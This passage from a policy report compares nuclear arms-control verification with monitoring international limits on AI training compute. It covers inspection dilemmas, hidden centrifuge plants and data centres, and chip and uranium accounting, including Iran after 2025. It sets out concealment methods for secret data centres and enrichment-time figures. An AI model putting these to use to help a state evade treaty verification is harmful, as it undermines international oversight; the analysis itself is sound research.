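The 24 technologies do not include AI chips. Vaynman and Volpe left out components, such as microprocessors, and manufacturing equipment because these are not weapons in themselves. Any place for AI chips in the table is therefore an inference. In the appendix, they quickly score some of the excluded technologies and rate both semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which would put them in the dead zone. But they warn that the absence of treaties on such goods proves little, since states have had few reasons to want any.

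They are more definite about AI itself, and expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". The difference between a military AI system and a civilian one probably lies deep in the code, and no government will want to show its code to a rival that could use it to learn about many other weapons and products. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, similarly calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. It says the real competition is over inputs, including computing power and chip factories.

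However, inspectors can count compute and fabs. The pessimistic forecast is about limits on military AI, which would require inspectors to know what a system is for. Most proposals for monitoring chips do not require this. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above the limit, whether a bank or an army ran it. Inspectors would have to measure the size of the run and distinguish training from ordinary use, but not determine its purpose.

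A limit on size would therefore move AI compute out of the dead zone and towards the disclosure problem, where states have often reached agreements. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited warships without inspections, because intelligence services could see what was being built. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe allowed visits but restricted their timing and location. A similar approach for chips would mean monitoring buildings and power use mostly from outside, with short visits for specific checks. However, the limit would also stop harmless civilian runs.

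Coe and Vaynman's comparison suggests that checking chips as they are made should be easier than checking what data centres do with them, because there are fewer sites and no military users on the premises. Fabs would still be awkward to inspect. Most of what advanced fabs make is not for AI, so inspectors would see many unrelated products, as well as TSMC's own methods. CoWoS packaging lines look easier to inspect because they work mostly on AI chips, so inspectors would see far fewer unrelated products.

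Vaynman and Volpe have since proposed another way out of the dead zone in a chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. They want leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" that would make military AI easier to recognise, for example by requiring it to run on separate hardware or carry a mark that others could check. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets. But the plan depends on armies using only the marked systems, and because a trained model is a file, an army could copy an unmarked civilian one and use it in secret.

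### Why an honest state may refuse

Governments that refuse inspections often look as if they have something to hide. Coe and Vaynman show that a state might refuse even if it had every intention of keeping its promise. Their model has one state that could arm in secret and another that watches it. Without inspections, a deal between them can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the deal can offer the first state for keeping its word, G is what that state would gain from becoming armed, k is the cost of trying, and δ is the weight both states give to the future. The left side is a cheating state's expected loss from being discovered, and the right side is its expected gain from cheating.

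Suppose that G is five times S, and ignore the cost and the discounting. If secret arming has a 10% chance of success in each period, the other state must have at least a 44% chance of noticing a failed attempt. If the chance of success rises to 15% and nothing else changes, the required chance of noticing rises to 71%. States therefore have to watch each other more closely when a technology lets one of them get ahead faster, which is a problem for AI if a lead of a few months could be decisive.

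Inspections improve the chance of detecting cheating, but they may also give the inspecting side an advantage in a war or an arms race. If deterring cheating takes more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, the two sides can't make a deal, even one that would leave both better off.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq's dealings with the United States after 1990, in the talks between the great powers before the Second World War, and in the Cold War. These three contests account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because Saddam Hussein believed that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him. The inspections could never reassure the United States, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

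Iraq also shows a gap in the two-variable theory. Inspections there threatened the survival of the government, even though the inspectors were looking for weapons with a narrow military role, which under the theory should have made their visits fairly harmless. The harm an inspection can do to a state depends on the state as well as the technology, as Iran's more recent limits on IAEA inspectors also suggest. Coe and Vaynman expect the harm to be lowest where private firms own the sites and a free press already reports on most of what the government does. An agreement to inspect data centres could therefore be riskier for China than for the United States, though American AI companies might have more commercial secrets to lose.

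### What inspectors would learn in a data centre

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, applies this research to a specific agreement. The United States and China would each declare every training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. Neither would have to stop training, but each would get some warning of what the other was about to achieve. Daley assumes that both would want this, which is plausible only if neither expects a small lead to become permanent.

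To check that a run had stayed below the threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips a site had, how they were connected, how busy they were, what traffic passed between them and what job was running. The answers would also show how quickly a country could pool its computing power in a crisis, where its weak points were and which sites did secret government work. They might reveal how a leading company trains its models, which is probably its most valuable secret. Although a data centre resembles an enrichment plant in size and power supply, it differs greatly in that one large cluster can serve scientists, paying customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces at the same time.

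Daley's second warning is that better instruments may not help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argued that technology which improves monitoring can also improve espionage, making states less willing to accept it. AI makes this worse because it is good at drawing conclusions from limited data. A series of reports on total chip use alone could show how often a laboratory ran experiments. Combined with satellite pictures, job advertisements and shipping records, the reports might reveal when the next model was due. A government would also have to consider what its rival's future AI systems could work out from data it handed over today.

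The last warning is that domestic opponents of an agreement can always ask for more certainty, because no instrument can determine how much uncertainty is acceptable. In the debates on a nuclear test ban, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but nobody knew how practical it was. Opponents assumed that it would be easy, while supporters stressed how difficult it was and what would happen to a country that was caught. A limit on AI training could face a similar objection, since someone can always describe a way to spread a training run over enough sites to escape notice.

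Daley argues that the three problems make one another worse. Fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, which leaves more doubt. Opponents in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. This is a forecast, because no two governments have yet tried to negotiate such an agreement, but each part of it has happened in other negotiations. It explains why better sensors alone might not bring governments any closer to a treaty.

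### Checks that reveal less

Supporters of monitoring have a promising answer to much of this, which is to give inspectors less to see. The INF Treaty is a nuclear precedent. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told the two apart by using a detector outside the missile to measure neutrons coming from the warheads.

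Fujimoto and Benz doubt that AI has any equivalent, because no instrument can measure whether a model will do harm. This is a serious objection to inspecting models but a weaker one to inspecting chips, because the size of a training run is a physical quantity that depends on how many chips ran and for how long. In principle, a chip could keep a sealed record of its work and produce a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the other side could learn that a run had stayed below 10²⁴ operations, but nothing about the model, the data or the method.

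Such checks need what Daley calls "filterability". It must be technically possible to separate the answer inspectors need from the secrets around it, and the inspected state must be able to verify what information leaves the site. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they see is not enough. Managed access at chemical plants was an early version of this, though it used safes and covers to protect secrets instead of mathematics.

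So far, the supporting evidence comes from small demonstrations. Researchers have measured and reduced how much information leaks in six narrow verification tasks. Daley considers this useful but far from proof that a whole system could withstand a hostile government. OpenMined's demonstration with Anthropic involved only willing partners. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart did not think chips could yet resist tampering by a determined government. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about both technology and politics, which is sensible when the likely opponent is a government with its own chip designers and intelligence services.

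Daley wants laboratories, chip makers and government agencies to start attacking candidate systems now to learn what each can detect, what information it reveals and how quickly it raises an alarm. An international group of scientists spent two decades on similar work for the nuclear test ban. AI researchers would have to work much faster and repeat the tests as training methods changed. Even a perfect proof would cover only the chips that produced it, so inspectors would still need another way to find undeclared chips.

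## Whether a hidden plant or data centre can be found

Cameras, seals and chip records cover only the sites that inspectors know about, so a state that wants to break an agreement can build an undeclared plant or data centre. Whether anyone finds it depends on signs such as its size, electricity use and heat, and the people and purchases it needs. These signs are very weak for a centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. They are strong for a data centre that trains a leading AI model, but one that trains a much smaller model can be almost as hard to find as the centrifuge plant.

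### What a centrifuge plant gives away

*Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* describes a plant with 1,000 P-2 centrifuges, the second type Pakistan developed. The plant could produce 25 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium a year, which is close to the IAEA's significant quantity. It would cover about 500 square metres, not much more than a basketball court, and draw about 200 kilowatts.

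Gaseous diffusion plants were much easier to find than centrifuge plants because they were huge and used so much power, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* also notes. They used about 10,000 watts per square metre of floor. A typical centrifuge plant uses about 160, roughly as much as a restaurant, so an infrared camera cannot distinguish it from other buildings. The small P-2 plant would use about 400 watts per square metre, still only a twenty-fifth of what a diffusion plant used.

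A centrifuge plant also releases little uranium, because most of its pipes run below atmospheric pressure and a leak mainly lets air in. Beyond a few kilometres, instruments cannot detect the gas that does get out. They could help to confirm a suspicion about a particular building, but not to search a whole country.

Purchases are a better clue when a state buys abroad, as Libya did. But if Kemp is right about simple centrifuges, there may be few purchases to trace. Albright described the result in Electricity Forum as "a small plant that's very hard to find."

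The plant would also need about 5.5 tonnes of natural uranium to make 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%, assuming that the waste keeps 0.3% uranium-235. The state must first convert the natural uranium into hexafluoride gas at a second secret plant, or get the gas from a declared one. Starting from about half a tonne of reactor fuel would be much quicker, but IAEA inspectors keep accounts of such fuel. If it went missing, they might suspect that a hidden plant existed, but they would not learn where it was.

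### How four secret plants came to light

The best-known cases are two plants in Iran and two in North Korea.

| Plant | Work on the site began | Became public | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran | About 2001 | August 2002 | An exile group named the site |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006 or earlier | September 2009 | Western intelligence agencies found it, and Iran then declared it |
| Yongbyon, North Korea | 2009, according to North Korea | November 2010 | North Korea showed it to American visitors |
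| Kangson, North Korea | About 2002 | 2018 | Independent analysts identified it in satellite pictures, after US intelligence had reportedly known of it for years |

The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, named Natanz at a press conference in Washington but thought the site was for making reactor fuel. Many analysts suspect that an intelligence service had given the group the information. In December 2002, Albright's institute published commercial satellite pictures and identified the site as a probable enrichment plant, which Iran confirmed in February 2003. Iran had kept Natanz secret for only a year or two, but it had hidden the centrifuge programme behind it for more than 15 years.

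IAEA inspectors uncovered much of Iran's enrichment work from before Natanz, although they did not discover Natanz itself. Iran had tested centrifuges at a workshop in Tehran called Kalaye Electric. It kept inspectors from taking samples there for months while it renovated the building. When inspectors wiped the surfaces in August 2003, the samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. Iran then admitted that it had enriched small amounts in 1999 and 2002.

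Iran's Fordow enrichment plant lies inside a mountain near Qom. American, British and French intelligence agencies had watched the site for several years before Iran wrote to the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009, apparently because Iran had learned that they knew. The three governments announced the discovery four days later. Inspectors who visited that October found room for about 3,000 centrifuges, but none had been installed.

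The size of Fordow was evidence of its purpose. The early centrifuges Iran was using each provide between one and three separative work units (SWU) a year, so 3,000 of them would provide at most 9,000. A large power reactor needs 110,000 or more a year. The plant could have supplied at most about 8% of one reactor's fuel, but it could have enriched enough uranium for roughly one bomb a year.

North Korea is the more worrying case. In 2008 American officials were reported to have found traces of highly enriched uranium on documents from North Korea, which suggested that it had an enrichment plant but did not show where. In November 2010 North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker, a former head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, a hall at Yongbyon containing what it said were 2,000 centrifuges. Yongbyon was probably the most closely watched place in the country, and the hall's new blue roof was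 visible in satellite images, but outsiders had not known what was under it. Hecker doubted that North Korea could have built such a plant in 18 months without practising somewhere else.

Kangson, near Pyongyang, may have been that other place. Experts disagreed about its purpose even after analysts published its location. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, argued in 2020 that the building more likely made centrifuge parts. In 2024 North Korea released photographs of Kim Jong Un walking through an enrichment hall. Several analysts matched the hall to Kangson, and the IAEA now describes the site as an undeclared enrichment plant, more than 20 years after construction began.

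IAEA inspectors were not the first to find any of these four plants. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. The IAEA has no spies, and its members would probably not want it to have any, so it depends on governments to share what they know. They may not, because revealing a discovery may also reveal how their intelligence services made it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls this a "disclosure dilemma". The years of silence about Fordow and Kangson are consistent with this, though governments may have had other reasons to wait.

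These cases show that a small plant can stay secret for years even when the state that built it is under heavy suspicion, and that human sources matter at least as much as satellites. We cannot use them to estimate how often searches succeed, because the list leaves out any plant that nobody has found.

### What a data centre gives away

A data centre turns almost all of its electricity into heat, and its owner has to get rid of that heat. Cooling equipment is therefore the most useful thing to look for from above. *How to Catch a GPU* works out how the equipment changes with the number of chips, measured in Nvidia H100s or their equivalent:

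| Chips | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Where else such equipment appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, which look like long boxes | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings |

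A site with 10,000 chips stands out because it needs heavy cooling but fits into a small building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

The evidence from actual searches is thin but agrees with this. Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every one above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts. An intelligence agency with sharper images might do better. But this is a single study, and it shows only that a search can work above 10 megawatts when nobody is trying to hide the data centres.

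Electricity records could help where satellite pictures do not. Most commercial buildings use far more power by day than at night, while a data centre's demand is nearly flat. But demand is also nearly flat at cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories. The United States had 137 large cryptocurrency mines by one government count. An investigator would also need the power company's records, which a government hiding a data centre would not hand over.

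Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that a government could hide a data centre by putting the chips underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, or building inside a power station, where heavy electrical equipment is normal. Scher and Thiergart point out that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each producing tens of megawatts or more. A state with similar reactors might power a hidden site without drawing on the public grid. Scher and Thiergart conclude that a national government could probably hide 5,000 chips, if it had them.

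Concealment creates other evidence, however. Few companies know how to build a data centre under water, for example, so a government that hired one would have to trust its employees to keep quiet. For this reason, Baker and colleagues rely more on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies than on satellite pictures. The published credits list 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's first Gemini model, probably not including the people who built the data centres. Kemp's centrifuge plant would need only a few dozen people. A secret AI project therefore seems more likely to leak, though Baker and colleagues expect the number of people involved to fall as AI takes over more of the work. A government could also choose loyal staff and watch them closely, as North Korea presumably did.

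The last clue to a hidden data centre is its chip purchases, since almost every state has to buy AI chips or get them from someone who did. Centrifuges offer no close equivalent, because a state can make simple ones in its own workshops. Wasil and colleagues suggest checking customs records for a surge in chip imports larger than a country's declared data centres could use. This would not work well against a country that made its own chips or smuggled them in.

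The purpose of a data centre is harder to establish than that of an enrichment plant, even after the site is found. A secret hall full of centrifuges has few innocent explanations, but an undeclared data centre may belong to a bank or a weather service. Satellite pictures can show its rough size but not what it computes. Inspectors who arrived after the owner had removed the chips would find an empty hall with a large power supply, and nothing like the uranium particles found at Kalaye Electric.

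### What researchers have found from satellite pictures

Epoch AI has made the most thorough public attempt to map large AI data centres. When its survey began in 2025, it covered 13 large American sites with a total of about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or around 15% of all that chip manufacturers had delivered, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

The method combines satellite pictures with paperwork. At New Albany in Ohio, where Meta is building a data centre called Prometheus, the researchers used land-use maps, permits for gas turbines, and pictures of the cooling equipment. They estimated that the site drew about 691 megawatts and had cost $18 billion to build, TechSpot reported. The site is roughly 70 times the size at which Clymer's program began to fail.

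Outsiders have some time to notice such a site while it is being built, but not much. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, last updated in November 2026. Epoch AI has also begun to study sites outside the United States, and published a report that month on Huawei's data centre at Horinger in China. Foreign researchers can therefore study at least some Chinese sites without an inspection agreement.

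This work is good evidence that outsiders can measure a large data centre once they know where to look, but weaker evidence that they could find a secret one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the researchers discover sites mainly through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media, and then examine satellite pictures and permits. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes the same use of building permits and local legal documents. A state hiding a data centre would not publish such announcements or documents. Satellite pictures would still be available, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that they are valuable because they can be used to check what companies and permits disclose. But without an announcement, searchers would have far more buildings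 to examine.

Sales records cover more chips than the map does. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. By the paper's guess, further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which would be a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden site. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be.

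### One training run and one bomb

Suppose that an agreement bans training runs of 10²⁶ operations (FLOP), and a government decides to do one in secret. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is a realistic rate for an H100, the run takes

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the government needs about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts for each chip, including its share of the networking and cooling, the site draws about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 40,000 American homes. Scher and Thiergart's figure of 6 megawatts for 5,000 chips gives 39 megawatts, so the estimate doesn't depend much on the exact chip or building.

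Kemp's centrifuge plant could run on one diesel generator, while the data centre would need about 15 of the largest backup generators used at such sites. The chips alone would cost around $1 billion at 2025 prices, but Kemp estimated that the whole centrifuge plant could cost as little as $20 million. A training run of this size is therefore much harder to hide than a plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year.

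The result changes quickly with the size of the run. Of the treaty proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, four set a limit above which training is forbidden, and the limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. With the same chips and the same 90 days, the hidden sites would look like this:

| Secret activity | Machines | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10²⁷ operations | 320,000 chips | 450 megawatts |
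| Training run of 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 chips | 45 megawatts |
| Training run of 10²⁵ operations | 3,200 chips | 4.5 megawatts |
| Training run of 10²⁴ operations | 320 chips | 0.45 megawatts |
| Enriching uranium for about one bomb a year | 1,000 P-2 centrifuges | 0.2 megawatts |

At 10²⁷ operations, the site would be almost as conspicuous as Meta's in Ohio. At 10²⁴, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, it would draw only about twice as much power as the small centrifuge plant and could also run on one diesel generator. Satellites would be very unlikely to find a site that small, so enforcing the treaty would depend on records and informants. A lower limit would be easier for a government to break in secret, but advocates of strict limits may have to lower theirs as compute needs fall.

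A government could also make the site smaller by taking longer. Over a year, the run of 10²⁶ operations would need only about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts, close to the size at which Clymer's program began to miss things. Spreading the work across several sites weakens all of these signs, because each site needs less power, cooling and space. Both choices have drawbacks, since AI advances a lot in a year and every extra site needs more staff who might talk.

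### How much a state could hide

*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that outsiders would find most undisguised sites with 10,000 chips or more. If a state tried to hide its sites, the paper cannot rule out secret ones with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would probably be difficult. The run of 10²⁶ operations would need a number of chips in the middle of this range, where detection is uncertain.

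The closest thing to published odds is an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In July 2026 it released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to put their AI chips in data centres that both can audit. The group estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% (an 80% interval) of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. A reader quotes this interval in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is close to the pessimistic end of the group's range.

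Of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counted, those percentages come to between about 20,000 chips (0.1%) and 280,000 (1.4%). The run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 0.16%, so a government would have enough chips for it across nearly the whole range. Smugglers alone brought at least 290,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), although that is not evidence that anyone has hidden them in one place.

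The AI Futures Project replies, in effect, that a secret project of this size would be too small to matter for a long time. It calculates that a government with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That is a good answer to the worry that a rival will win a race, but it is less convincing if a single forbidden model could do great harm.

The estimate is also a judgement about how many chips could go missing, not about the chance that a search would find a particular building. It assumes that the American government carries out the group's policies well. The group's members had different intuitions about the estimate while writing, and they list secret projects among the subjects that most need further research.

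### A test that would settle it

Measuring a detection rate would require hiding sites on purpose and asking others to find them, because neither past discoveries nor present surveys can provide one. Both Wasil and colleagues, and Baker and colleagues, want such exercises, known as red-teaming, in which one team plays the cheater.

A cheap first version could use existing data centres. The organisers would choose a region where power companies and chip sellers had given them a complete list of data centres, then give the searchers satellite pictures but no announcements or permits. This would show how much of Epoch AI's success depends on companies being open about what they build.

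For the full test, a government could set up disguised sites of 1, 5, 10 and 45 megawatts in factories, tunnels and power stations, with cold stores and cryptocurrency mines nearby as decoys. Large electric heaters, which engineers already use to test power supplies, could replace most of the chips because they give off the same heat. Searchers would not know how many sites there were, and some regions would have none, so the organisers could also count false alarms. A similar building with a constant load of 200 kilowatts could represent a centrifuge plant, though it would give off no traces of uranium.

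Searchers would need to find 29 out of 29 hidden sites of a given size before anyone could be 95% confident that they find at least 90% of such sites. If they really find 90%, the chance that they find all 29 is 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%. No published search for deliberately hidden data centres comes close to 29 out of 29.

Searchers would also have a deadline. In the example above, training takes only 90 days, after which the government can copy the model elsewhere and empty the building. A three-year search for an enrichment plant would still be a success for most purposes if the plant had not yet started, as at Fordow, but a search that long would be too late to stop a training run that began as soon as the data centre was ready.

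Even this exercise would leave out some difficulties of real cases. Volunteers playing the cheater would not face prison for talking, and the organisers could not easily imitate a foreign network of informants or a government hunting for those informants. The results would therefore be more reliable for satellite pictures and power records than for whistleblowers and spies. Intelligence agencies would probably want to keep the details secret to avoid helping cheaters, but they could still publish how many sites of each size the searchers had missed.

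## Whether uranium and chips can be counted and kept track of

If uranium or chips were moved from a declared site to a secret enrichment plant or data centre, good records at the declared site would give the first warning. The IAEA keeps such records for uranium. Nobody keeps a comparable register of AI chips, although chips are in some ways easier to count than uranium.

### How inspectors account for uranium

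The operator of a declared plant records all the nuclear material that enters and leaves. From time to time the operator also measures everything on the premises, and IAEA inspectors check the result. They then compare the two using a balance equation:

MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

PB is the stock at the start of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock the operator measured at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". A plant that started with 500 kilograms of uranium, received 1,000 and shipped 900 should have 600 left. If it has only 598, then 2 kilograms are unaccounted for.

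Those 2 kilograms could reflect measurement error rather than theft, because an enrichment plant handles uranium as a gas and no scale or laboratory test is perfect. The IAEA puts the normal error at 0.2% for such plants, 0.3% for plants that make uranium fuel, and 1% for plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. These values come from experience in the 1970s, so a modern plant may do better. For separate objects such as finished fuel assemblies, the records should match the count exactly, and inspectors investigate any difference.

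An error of 0.2% matters more as a plant gets bigger. A plant that enriches fuel for one large reactor takes in uranium containing about 1.6 tonnes of uranium-235 a year, so its error would be about 3 kilograms. The significant quantity for low-enriched uranium is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, and a loss of that size would be obvious. But a plant the size of Orano's in France, with a capacity of 7.5 million separative work units (SWU) a year, takes in more than 50 times as much. Its error would be about 170 kilograms, and a single yearly balance could easily miss a loss of 75 kilograms.

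To have a 95% chance of noticing a 75-kilogram loss and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, inspectors would need an error below about 23 kilograms. With one balance a year, they can achieve this only at plants of up to about 1 million SWU. At bigger plants, they have to divide the accounts into smaller areas or shorter periods and also use other evidence.

A dishonest operator could remove a little uranium at a time, so that each loss looks like measurement error. Inspectors look for this by adding up the differences over several periods, since genuine errors should partly cancel out. The operator could also falsify the records, borrow uranium from another plant for the day of the inspection, or replace a fuel assembly with a dummy.

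Seals and cameras make most of these tricks harder. Once inspectors have measured a cylinder and sealed it, they only need to check at the next visit that the seal is intact. Cameras record whether anyone moved the cylinder in between. The IAEA calls the result "continuity of knowledge". If this continuity is lost, for example because a camera was off for a month, inspectors have to measure everything again, and they may never find out what happened during the gap.

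How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium metal, 1 to 3 weeks for highly enriched uranium in a pure compound, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rule that the time allowed for detection should roughly match these conversion times, though it may be longer in a state where the agency has found no sign of secret nuclear work.

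The IAEA (2025) aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. A well-prepared state could make that uranium into bomb parts in one to three weeks, so even if the system worked as intended, the agency might not detect the loss until after the parts were ready.

### How little enrichment a bomb needs

The IAEA's significant quantity of highly enriched uranium contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Producing that much from natural uranium, at 90% enrichment, takes about 5,400 SWU. This is about 4% of the work needed for a large reactor's yearly fuel, which the World Nuclear Association puts at 140,000 SWU, and less than a thousandth of what a plant the size of Orano's can do in a year.

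Inspectors at a large plant cannot find a very small irregularity just by balancing the declared uranium. An operator could bring in undeclared uranium, enrich it at night and remove it without affecting the accounts. Inspectors therefore also check how the pipes connect the centrifuges and take samples to look for traces of highly enriched uranium, which should not be present in a plant that makes only reactor fuel.

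As Holdren's figures showed, a state that starts with enriched uranium has much less work left to do. The table shows what it would take to produce one significant quantity of uranium enriched to 90% from different starting points. The last column is based on the previous section's small plant, whose 1,000 P-2 centrifuges provide about 4,800 SWU a year.

| Starting material | Uranium needed | Separative work | Time in the small plant |
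|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6.1 tonnes | 5,400 SWU | 13 months |
| 5% (reactor fuel) | 530 kg | 1,540 SWU | 4 months |
| 20% | 157 kg | 260 SWU | 20 days |
| 60% | 49 kg | 60 SWU | 5 days |

The calculation assumes that the waste keeps 0.3% uranium-235 in the first two rows, 5% in the third and 20% in the last. A state in a hurry would accept waste this rich and could enrich it again later. Real plants would be slower, since operators need time to fill and rearrange the cascades. Still, inspectors pay so much attention to stocks because a state with enough 60% uranium has done almost 99% of the enrichment work, and a plant that would otherwise need more than a year could finish in days.

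### Iran before and after June 2025

Iran is the hardest recent test of this system, because inspectors were tracking its large stock of uranium enriched to 60% until a war stopped them.

Inspectors had good information when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), they had visited the main plant at Natanz on 27 May, Fordow on 10 June and the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June. Iran's three operating plants had 125 full-sized cascades. The agency estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 6,024.4 kilograms enriched to up to 5%, 184.1 kilograms to up to 20% and 440.9 kilograms to up to 60%.

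Inspectors accounted very accurately for material that a state was producing every day. They had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60% and estimated the other 8 kilograms from the plants' past operation. Those 8 kilograms contained less than 5 kilograms of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity.

Inspectors knew much less about Iran's centrifuges. Since February 2021, Iran had kept them out of the workshops where centrifuges are made, and in June 2022 it removed the IAEA's cameras. The agency says it can never work out how many centrifuges Iran made in that period. It also had unanswered questions about undeclared nuclear material at several sites, and on 12 June 2025 its board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement.

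Baker found no known major failure of the strongest widely used form of IAEA safeguards, although it had faced few serious attempts to cheat. That form requires an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021, so safeguards there were already weakened when the war interrupted them.

On the day the bombing began, Iran's foreign minister wrote that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material. The IAEA replied that Iran had to declare any uranium it moved. The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of June because they were in danger, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed in Cairo that September on new inspection procedures, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November.

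The IAEA reported in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that by June 2026 it could give no information about the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium. Satellite images had shown vehicles regularly moving around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, but the images could not show whether anyone had taken uranium out. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and in early June inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station.

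Little had changed by the end of 2026. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran had declared it the day before the first attacks, and inspectors had planned to visit on the day the bombing began. In November 2026 they still did not know exactly where it was or whether it contained nuclear material. The agency asked Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. A few days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

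The missing stock is large by the agency's standards, since the 60% uranium alone contains about ten significant quantities. If Iran still has all of it and could run a hidden plant with 1,000 P-2 centrifuges, it could make enough 90% uranium for nine bombs in about six weeks. The whole 60% stock would weigh only about 650 kilograms as hexafluoride, not counting its cylinders, so a few trucks could have moved it.

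The uranium accounts were accurate until inspectors lost access, first because of the bombing and then because Iran refused to let them return. The attacks were also an extreme form of technology denial, and they show that denial can undermine monitoring. They destroyed or badly damaged the plants that inspectors knew best, but left governments with a 17-month-old estimate of the uranium that worried them most.

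### What makes chips easier or harder to count

Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so inspectors could account for them as they do for fuel assemblies. The number of chips present should match the register exactly. If an owner had 10,000 chips on the register and 9,990 in the building, measurement error could not explain the missing ten.

Checking that a chip is genuine is harder than checking a fuel assembly. Inspectors can use a radiation detector to tell a real fuel assembly from a dummy, but a chip emits no radiation, and a serial number on a label is easy to copy. Inspectors would have to switch the chip on and test it, or send it a challenge that only a chip with the right cryptographic key could answer.

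Chips are also easier to move in small lots than most nuclear material. A standard cylinder holds about 1.5 tonnes of enriched uranium, which at 5% enrichment contains just over one significant quantity, so a thief who wanted that much low-enriched uranium would have to take a whole cylinder. Servers with eight AI chips each can travel as ordinary freight, and a buyer can resell them abroad. But the training run of 10²⁶ operations in the previous section would need 32,000 chips, or 4,000 such servers, so a smuggler would have to make many such shipments.

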